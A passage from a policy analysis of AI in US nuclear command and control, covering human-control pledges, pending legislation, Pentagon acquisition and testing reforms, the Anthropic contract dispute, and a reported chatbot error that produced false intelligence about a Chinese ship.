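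In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the official reply to the claim that America needs a Dead Hand: "No. We do not" (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). Shanahan said that no one in the Pentagon supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the one area that gave him pause. His center had no part in modernizing nuclear command.

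Shanahan gave two reasons for keeping humans in control. He called launching nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision", which applies however capable AI becomes. He also said the technology was immature and needed a lot of time for testing. AI has improved enormously since 2019, so anyone who relied only on its immaturity would now have to reconsider. Lowther had predicted that the limits of AI in 2019 might not hold "one, five, or ten years hence", and argued that critics demanded a perfection from machines that nobody expects of people. In March 2024 Lowther and McGiffin renewed their call in War on the Rocks, under the title "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

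### What governments have promised

Since 2021 governments have turned the refusal into public commitments that vary considerably in wording and force. Most of the texts below are in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Advice to the government | Authorizing the use of nuclear weapons |
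| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Government policy | Political control of the weapons |
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | Political commitment | Launch decisions and critical steps that inform them |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Executive policy | Launch decisions and critical steps that inform them |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
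| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decisions, checking orders, weapon functions |
| US report to the nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | Executive policy | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | Would bind if enacted | The decision to launch or detonate |

The commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls suggesting such a promise in mid-2021. He says defense officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI decide. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because the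 officials had more pressing things to argue about.

This bears on the fifth premise because, if Pentagon officials could not see why anyone would automate the launch decision, there was probably no such program for slow procurement to delay. It also means that the Pentagon gave up very little by making the promise in 2022, so the promise is a poor guide to what officials will do when keeping it means giving up something they want.

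The review went further than the commission by promising human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the warning and advice the President receives as well as the launch order. France and Britain joined the United States in similar words in August 2022, although Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that their joint paper never mentions AI. In its own strategy, Britain promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves plenty of room for AI in warning and planning.

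In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, would not call it an agreement, but considers it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

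Congress put a version into law that December, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section contains no prohibition, penalty or spending limit. It also expresses the sense of Congress that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, confirms that it allows AI in early warning.

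The Trump administration has kept the policy. In February 2026 a senior defense official told the Washington Post that a human remained in the loop, according to *Nuclear command and control*, an encyclopedia article. In its May 2026 report to the conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the administration promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The report omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". This may only be meant to shorten the sentence, but read literally, the new wording requires a person somewhere in the process, while the old wording required one at every critical step.

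### What Congress was considering in 2026

Congress has since moved toward a firmer rule. The defense act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. They include a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard way to assess models, both of which apply to military AI in general.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit AI and autonomous systems from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also have barred AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left out that provision. The committee's draft would also require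 records of system failures and near misses, and would give DOT&E more testing in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress had not enacted the act by early December, so the 2024 policy statement was still the only nuclear AI rule in American statute.

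### Ways around the wording

Even the Senate's ban might not stop what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Under their scheme, the president decides in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI only detects the attack and carries out the decision. A lawyer could argue that a human had decided to launch. The same argument would work against the Biden-Xi sentence. Section 1638 is less open to it, despite its weak language, because it refers to human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The 2022 commitments are also less open to it because they cover every critical step.

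Some supporters of human control want it to apply only to the first use of nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks that once a nuclear war has begun, AI will probably make many of the decisions, possibly including some about using nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president, decades from now, approving a plan under which autonomous weapons find and strike their own targets. Neither recommends this. The posture review's promise of human control covered decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it, which is hard to reconcile with a war run largely by machines.

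The vagueness of "human in the loop" is another weak point. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states share no definition of either term. Russia has opposed including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a settled legal meaning. Yet it told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. If Yarynich's account is still accurate, Perimeter arguably fits that description, since a duty crew decides whether to launch.

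A person can also be present without being in control. In a debate published as CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre recalled that the human operators nominally in charge of the American Patriot air-defence system did not understand what its automation was doing when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. That tactical missile crew had seconds to act, so the case overstates the difficulty for officers who have several minutes and several sensors to consult. But a president with fewer than ten minutes is closer to the Patriot crew than to someone reviewing a report at leisure. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle of keeping humans in control necessary but "woefully insufficient".

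### Where slowness may have mattered

The argument that slow procurement keeps AI out is stronger for warning and advisory systems. Officials want AI in these systems, and Section 1638 encourages it. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. No published rule forbids such uses, provided that people stay involved. If AI is still scarce in these systems, a decision to exclude it cannot fully explain why. Old equipment, lack of funding and long schedules are plausible causes, and General Cotton's 2025 remark about a gap still to bridge is consistent with them.

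Whether AI is scarce in nuclear command depends on what counts as AI. Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate, called it a "blanket fact" that AI is already used throughout nuclear command, including in the certified systems that assess missile attacks. Mineiro used a broad legal definition, which probably includes the fixed-rule programs of past decades, and admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate. Eight months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Both can be right if Mineiro meant older software and Shanahan meant modern machine learning.

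Planners' preference for software they can inspect and the department's focus on other uses of AI may also have slowed the adoption of machine learning. Nobody has published a case in which officials approved a learned model for missile warning and then waited years for the contract. Such a case would be the best evidence for the fifth premise, and classified records may contain one.

### What a gate adds, and how to remove it

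A rule against automated launch stays in force even if procurement speeds up or the software becomes very good. It also lets officials refuse a proposal at the start, before a program has contractors, a budget and supporters in Congress. And a government can announce the rule to its opponents, which may reassure them a little in a way that slow procurement would not.

These benefits depend on people keeping the rule, and most of the present rules are easy to drop. A new administration can write a new Nuclear Posture Review, and a president can change executive policy in a classified order. Officials have already removed such language once with little notice. Shanahan points out that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI promised human control over nuclear use, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered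 the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomous weapons. The order shows how quickly a president can reopen such a rule, though it does not show that the nuclear policy will change. A statutory ban would be harder to undo because Congress would have to vote to repeal it, though opponents could try each year through the defense bill.

Fear of a rival is the most likely reason for a state to drop the rule. No state can check whether another is keeping its promise because, as Vaddi says, governments closely guard how they use AI in their militaries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race for advanced AI would push states toward automating nuclear decisions. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep its pledge, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.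 Their precedent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built because it feared a surprise attack. A government that thought AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles would have the same fear.

If an American president abandoned the rule that keeps humans in control, slow acquisition would finally provide some protection. The military would still have to build the system, connect warning to launch orders and get it through nuclear certification. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system took ten years to develop. While the American system was being built, Congress could refuse to fund it, or a later president could cancel it. The protection would be weaker if the military had already installed AI that assesses attacks and recommends responses, because the only remaining step would be to let the software send its recommendation as an order. That step might take months, and outsiders might never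 hear of it.

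## Acquisition reform and faster ways to field software

Slow acquisition can delay nuclear AI after a president drops the rules on it only if acquisition stays slow, as the second premise assumes. It probably will for satellites, radars and aircraft. The average time to deliver a major system rose in 2026, and GAO noted that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up delivery. The premise is weaker for software, because since March 2025 the Pentagon has made its fastest ways of buying software the normal ones, and a program central to nuclear communications already uses them.

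### Three routes and what each leaves out

The software acquisition pathway comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. On the ordinary route, a service writes a detailed requirement, takes it through a review under the Joint Chiefs of Staff and then needs approval at each milestone. A program on the software pathway can begin with a short statement of users' needs and skip the joint review. It should have software ready for real use within about a year of starting development and release new versions at least once a year after that. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that government and company teams must also work in short cycles, using methods such as DevSecOps, in which programmers, security staff and operators check each small change together.

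On this pathway, testing happens in every cycle instead of in one long trial at the end. The independent check is the step most likely to be skipped. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, must oversee programs that the law classes as major. It has more discretion over the rest, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should require oversight of those too.

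An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most of the rules that govern federal contracts. A program office can run a quick competition, negotiate terms freely and hire companies that have never worked for the government. If a prototype succeeds, the office can usually buy the full product without another competition. Losing bidders also have fewer grounds for the protests that delay ordinary contracts. An other transaction changes only how the military hires and pays, so it doesn't remove any test or security review. The Space Force planned 13 of these agreements, worth more than $500 million in total, between May and July 2026 for a single group of programs, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force delivers rapid tech awards for commercial industry* (2026).

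The quickest route is to buy something a company already sells. In a "commercial solutions opening", the military describes a problem and companies propose finished or nearly finished products, so officials write few requirements and do little development themselves. The main step left is getting an authority to operate, the security approval that every military computer system needs. Officials can shorten that step by accepting another office's existing approval, a practice called reciprocity. Commercial AI models suit this route especially well because a new version may arrive as an update to a service the military already pays for. The military then relies mostly on the company's testing, plus whatever testing it has time to do itself.

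### The changes since March 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began his acquisition reforms with software. In the Department of Defense memo *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), issued on 6 March, he made the software pathway the preferred route for all software in business and weapon systems. He also made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default ways to buy it wherever the law allows, and forbade the services to issue guidance restricting this choice unless a statute required it.

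On 27 May, Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military positions and ended its contractor support within a week (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He said he did so because an internal review had found redundant work, beyond what the law requires, that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

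The Acquisition Transformation Strategy followed in November. It put portfolio acquisition executives in charge of groups of related programs and gave them more authority to decide where the money goes. These executives can settle many of the budget and requirements disputes that used to stop a program for months. Ending these idle delays does little to reduce safety.

Congress put a check on the cuts to testing in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the AI provisions in the earlier House and Senate committee drafts. Some directed the department to bring in commercial AI, while others directed it to set up governance rules and teams to assess models.

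Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 goes further than any of these. It requires the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to remove. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in April, also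 tells its leaders to dismantle barriers.

Unlike a gate, the 30-day target fixes the date and leaves testers to do what they can by then. A month may be long enough for some purposes, and the roughly 3,000 automated sessions that Li, Hays and colleagues needed to test coding agents would fit into one. But a month of ordinary use without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one every ten days. Training crews on a new model's behavior also takes longer than a month, and the next model may be out by then.

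Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the pace was extraordinary for a department that had spent years developing ways to test AI throughout its life cycle. She also pointed out that the strategy lets the board waive requirements without requiring other safeguards in their place. The second objection is more serious, because a fast schedule could still be safe if other checks replaced the waived ones.

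### How far the reforms reach NC3

Neither the software memo nor the public text of the AI strategy mentions nuclear command, either to speed it up or to exempt it, though the strategy also has classified annexes. The strategy did give every combatant command, including STRATCOM, 30 days to name at least three AI projects and appoint an officer to lead its work on AI. Nobody has published STRATCOM's projects.

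The fast routes reached NC3 before Hegseth's reforms. The best example is Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS), the satellite system that will carry the president's orders to nuclear forces. *Evolved Strategic SATCOM Program Uses Innovative Competition*, a May 2023 press release from Space Systems Command, describes it as the Pentagon's first space program to put different parts on different routes. FORGE, the ground software for the new missile-warning satellites, also uses a fast route.

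| Part of NC3 | Route | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ESS satellites | Middle tier for prototypes, then the ordinary route | Contract for the first two in July 2025 |
| ESS encryption equipment | Ordinary route | Not public |
| ESS ground software | Software pathway, with other transactions | Final agreement for mission planning in July 2026 |
| FORGE | Middle tier, then the software pathway | Operational version in development |

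The ESS managers kept the encryption equipment on the ordinary route, which suggests that they chose the speed of each part separately.

The ground software includes a mission-planning application that divides the satellites' capacity among users around the world. If it failed in a war, the president might be unable to reach nuclear forces through these satellites. In *The Future of Space Force Software Acquisitions*, Barasha, Jung and Chong explain how their program office bought it. Work began in October 2022. The team spent 580 days meeting satellite operators, testers, mission planners and cybersecurity staff to settle what the software should do before asking companies for proposals. Formal requirements already existed, but the team thought building directly from them would produce software nobody could use.

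Five teams of companies then received $300,000 each and six months to write software for the same task, working with simulated terminals and satellites. The office wanted to see how well they wrote code before choosing, because companies often win contracts with promises they don't keep. It also required the contest's programmers to stay on for later phases, so that no company could win with its best people and then replace them. The next phase offered up to two teams $20 million each for 14 months of further prototyping. SatNews' *Space Force Awards $287 Million Software Contract to Sphinx Defense* (2026) reports that the Space Force chose Sphinx Defense in July 2026 to finish the job under a $287 million agreement. Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award* attributes the decision to an acting portfolio acquisition executive,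 so the November 2025 overhaul has reached NC3 as well.

Barasha and colleagues forecast that the ESS ground system, their own program, will enter service in under six years, when about twelve is typical. Almost four years had already passed when the Space Force signed the final agreement. Another part of ESS has run late despite using a fast acquisition route. Everstine reports in *USSF Still Has Room For Cost-Plus Awards* that the program had made less progress than expected under its middle-tier contracts.

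Even so, the program is a good example of saving time without reducing scrutiny. The software's future users helped choose its developer, and they must accept the software before it is finished. Most of the time saved came from avoiding work on the wrong product. The program is less reassuring for anyone who relies on slow acquisition to keep AI out. Public descriptions of the application do not mention AI, but the team sorted its functions into those that software could perform alone and those that needed an operator in or on the loop. A later release, which might take months on the software pathway, could move a function from one group to the other or replace fixed rules with a learned model.

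### Nuclear certification has not visibly changed

Software acquired faster would still need nuclear certification. The rules for NC3 are largely classified, but the Air Force publishes its rules for nuclear weapons and the systems that carry them. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), nobody may use software in nuclear operations until it is certified. The design has to pass checks for safety and for compatibility with the weapon, and it needs approved safety rules and technical manuals. Then the first unit to use the system has to train its people, screen them for reliability and pass an inspection.

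The Air Force amended this instruction on 17 March 2026, about two months after the AI strategy came out. According to its summary of changes, the amendment updated web links, added a tool for tracking applications and made administrative corrections. If the Air Force had wanted to exempt fast-route software, this amendment would have been a natural place to do it.

The certification rules could still loosen in other ways. In June 2025, the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* described staff rewriting the safety criteria for nuclear weapon software, which could make the rules stricter or looser. Trimble's *Pentagon Seeks To Streamline Certification For New Nukes* reports that the Pentagon is looking for ways to certify new weapons faster, but this concerns warheads, not warning systems. The certification program rests on an Air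 Force instruction, so on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has tried.

Air Force nuclear planners want to move faster but have not proposed dropping these checks. In Air University's *Nuclear Deterrence Acquisition, Institutional Constraints, and Agile Fielding*, a planning staff, a missile wing and a liaison officer for NC3 write that buying nuclear weapons is "not sufficiently agile" for a world with two major nuclear rivals. They ask whether certification and other controls now "impose strategic costs that are increasingly difficult to accept". They also rule out arguing against basic safety and security standards. The piece lists questions for researchers, so it shows where the pressure comes from but little about what the Air Force will do.

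The reform of the Sentinel program, which is building the next land-based nuclear missile, may be a better guide. A single official now has authority over the whole program. General Dale White, who oversees it, says in DVIDS's *Delivering deterrence* that this lets the program settle trade-offs quickly while "preserving the discipline this mission demands". The change removes the delays that occur when one office has to consult another. STRATCOM is also opening NC3 to new suppliers. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* describes an invitation to businesses and universities to work with the command's NC3 office. This could shorten the time between a company's idea and a proposal, but it does not certify anything.

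### The case for fielding faster

Supporters of the reforms argue first that delay also does harm. Lopez and Shinego write in *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, that slow software delivery leaves critical systems exposed to enemies who adapt. The danger is clearest in cyber defence. If an opponent discovers a flaw, a program that releases software every few months can fix it in the next version, while one that delivers once a decade needs a special repair.

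They also argue that many small updates are safer than one large delivery. When a release changes only a few things, engineers can usually tell which change caused a fault and go back to the previous version. By contrast, testers of OCX, the GPS control system that the Space Force cancelled in 2026, connected the whole system late and found problems everywhere at once. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, described the new approach as "rapid, incremental, buys", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*.

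GAO agrees with the reformers on this point. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations on testing in December 2025. GAO wanted testers involved from the start, repeated tests instead of a single late one, detailed digital models of each system, and regular feedback from users. The ESS program office did most of this.

The argument for small updates is weaker for machine learning, though, because a retrained model can amount to a new program even if the release schedule lists it as a small update. The Air Force also has to consider whether each modification requires nuclear recertification, so frequent releases would mean either frequent reviews or a habit of deciding that no review is needed.

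The reformers also argue that rivals are moving quickly, and the best public evidence comes from China. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, and they personally read a large share of those on command, sensing and communications. The Chinese military asked for software to combine intelligence, recommend targets and predict political unrest from news and social media. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small, and companies often had three to six months to deliver.

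Probasco and colleagues conclude that American leaders should support acquisition reform and rapid experiments. Their evidence fits a case for buying small AI tools faster, but it is a poor basis for speeding up NC3 purchases. A request for software does not show that anyone delivered it or that it worked, and buying a six-month experiment is different from buying a warning satellite. The study found no requests for major weapon systems. It also used only public documents, and a government is unlikely to publish requests for parts of its nuclear command.

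Two of the findings do concern nuclear forces. The Chinese military wants AI that can find American ships and submarines, and technology to counter American satellites. Success in either would threaten forces and sensors that NC3 depends on. The direct responses would be better deception, quieter submarines and more satellites, and Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in such defences. Using AI to assess missile warnings would not make submarines harder to find. Probasco and colleagues also recommend talks with China about decision-support software, to reduce the chance that one side's AI misreads the other's actions in a crisis.

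### Independent testing after the cuts

Critics worry most that faster acquisition has coincided with weaker testing. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth from members of the Senate and House armed services committees. The members want the cuts to DOT&E reversed and rely mainly on GAO's audit of DOT&E.

Sources differ on the size of the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians. A table in GAO's audit lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, while the letter, citing the same audit, gives 126. All three sources put the number of civilian positions left at 30. The letter omits that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The group covering space and strategic systems, which probably includes NC3, fell from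 14 positions to 3 and then recovered to 9.

Meanwhile, the number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the remaining officers had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support stopped. They told GAO that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also feared that the services might choose the middle tier to avoid operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs.

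Hegseth argued in the original memo that the office would keep every function the law requires and that the rest was duplication. The argument has some merit, since the services run most of the tests themselves, DOT&E never had a veto, and GAO accepted that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. GAO's evidence of greater risk also comes largely from the office's own staff, who know the work best but have an obvious stake in it. The senators' letter includes no example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, although a year may be too short for one to appear.

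Independent testers matter most when a program office is under pressure to meet a deadline, and the reforms have put many more offices under that pressure. Nuclear certification does not fully replace these testers, because only an operational test is likely to reveal that the system was designed to do the wrong thing or that tired crews misread the display.

It has also become harder for outsiders to judge whether new military systems work. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the senators. Those reports were one of the few public sources on the subject. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, says in IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* that AI is moving faster than the Pentagon's buying process, and that rules and standard tests are not keeping up with how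 fast militaries adopt it. Buying faster solves only the first of these problems.

### Suppliers' limits on use

The military depends on companies for the most capable AI models, and those companies can slow it down by forbidding some uses in their contracts. To end this, Hegseth's AI strategy directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

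This led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic was willing to sell to the military but would not allow its products to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it drop both limits, and in late February 2026 Anthropic refused. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were mixed.

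Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy already covered both. They objected to the principle that a private company could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, perhaps in the middle of one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were too unreliable for weapons that no person controls, that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that neither limit had yet interfered with a mission.

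Both sides have a point that matters for nuclear command. An officer who depends on a warning tool needs to know that it will work in every lawful situation, and a supplier's rule that blocked it at the wrong moment would cause an "always" failure. But the company may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and the AI strategy gives the customer only 30 days to find out.

Anthropic's limits, though, would have done little to slow the adoption of AI in nuclear command. The rule on autonomous weapons would presumably bar a system that launched nuclear weapons without a human decision, but the Pentagon has already rejected such a system. Officials do want software that assesses a missile warning or drafts options for the president, and neither limit covers it. The Pentagon can also easily get around a supplier's refusal if a competitor will accept the contract.

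The "any lawful use" wording makes the law more important. At present it would permit almost any use of AI in nuclear warning and planning, because Section 1638 states a policy but does not prohibit anything. If Congress enacts the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions, every contract with that wording would exclude such decisions, whatever the supplier's own rules.

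## AI tools that influence nuclear decisions from outside nuclear command

Software can influence nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies partly on intelligence reports, estimates of what an opponent intends, and the conventional options that planners have ready, and software outside NC3 can help produce all of these. This weakens the first premise of the argument for slowness, which is that AI reaches nuclear decisions through formal acquisition and so must first get through contracts, testing and nuclear certification.

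### How outside software can reach a nuclear decision

Formal missile warning starts when a sensor detects a launch. Intelligence agencies try to warn earlier, by using troop movements, intercepted messages and satellite photographs to judge whether a country is preparing to attack. AI has done some of this work for years. Fortune (2024) reported that an American contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. The company says it also alerts unnamed government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. One correct forecast is weak evidence of the software's accuracy. An alert like this could reach a commander deciding whether to raise the readiness of nuclear forces, and no NC3 program would have tested the software.

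Earlier intelligence also changes how officers interpret a formal warning. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, mainly because he expected a real attack to be massive. If an intelligence assessment that week had led him to expect a small first strike, the warning would have looked far more plausible.

Planning software influences nuclear decisions less directly. It may give a president more alternatives to nuclear use if it helps staff prepare conventional options quickly, but if it wrongly rules out a conventional option, nuclear use may look like the only choice left.

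AI could influence nuclear decisions by guiding conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear missiles. Military planners call efforts to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", and these can include cyber attacks, sabotage and air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict nuclear launches and identify what to disable. Much of the article concerns what may happen soon, so it is better evidence of intentions than of working systems. The danger it describes is still real. If software wrongly predicted a launch and the United States struck the missiles, the other side's leaders would have to decide whether to use their remaining weapons before losing them too.

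### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an AI error had spread through the military that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated that falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

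Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the military's elite units, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report.

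Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the problem, but this seems to misread CNN's account.

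Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, and it is unclear whether it was a commercial product or a government tool, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The two may differ little. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* cites an official's view that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. It is also unknown whether or how the military approved the tool, so we cannot tell whether the analyst broke a rule, or whether a slower approval process would have kept the chatbot away from classified data.

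The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, had no immediate comment, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators sent a letter asking the government to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The public account still rests on anonymous sources, and the letter relies on the same press reports.

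One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, because China could have answered a boarding with protests and sanctions. But a boarding would have been much harder to reverse than anything American forces did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when crews started bomber engines and a few aircraft took off.

None of the reports places the error inside NC3. The false claim was about nuclear components, but it affected a decision about a conventional operation, and no account mentions missile warning or launch procedures. The incident is still evidence against the first premise, because an AI error outside any nuclear acquisition program brought American forces close to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state. People prevented the confrontation by checking the source material, and procurement played no part.

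The check came late, probably in part because of the report's form. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. In June 1980, SAC's officers could see that something was wrong because the missile counts made no sense, but a chatbot writes equally fluent prose whether it is right or wrong. Combining the sources also hid a clue. An officer who reads a manifest next to an intercepted message may notice that neither mentions nuclear parts, but not if the report gives only the conclusion.

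A rule requiring every intelligence report to state which findings came from a chatbot might have let officials start their closer check before any aircraft took off. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require military AI to be traceable. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

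### Maven and the department's chatbots

Palantir's Maven Smart System is probably the most important AI system in American military operations. It combines data from many sources on one display and helps staff find and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed in May 2026 that American forces had used Maven for strike missions against Iran, according to a Breaking Defense report cited in a Chinese commentary on military AI from Fudan University.

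Maven had therefore been developed and used for years before the Iran war. The chatbots arrived much faster. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models. A month later, the AI Acceleration Strategy called for giving all three million military and civilian staff access to leading models "at all classification levels" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post). An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

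Four days may be enough for a tool that drafts routine memos, since users can read and correct them, but it is not enough to learn how a model fails when it combines classified intercepts with public data. The department gives the same general tool to people doing both kinds of work, so a test that suits one use doesn't show whether the other is safe. By the definition used here, a chatbot can be ready for office work but premature for intelligence analysis.

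The military can also change models abruptly. Desmarais (2026) describes media reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in operations targeting leaders in Venezuela and Iran. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. Whatever staff had learned about Claude's typical mistakes would apply only partly to another company's model.

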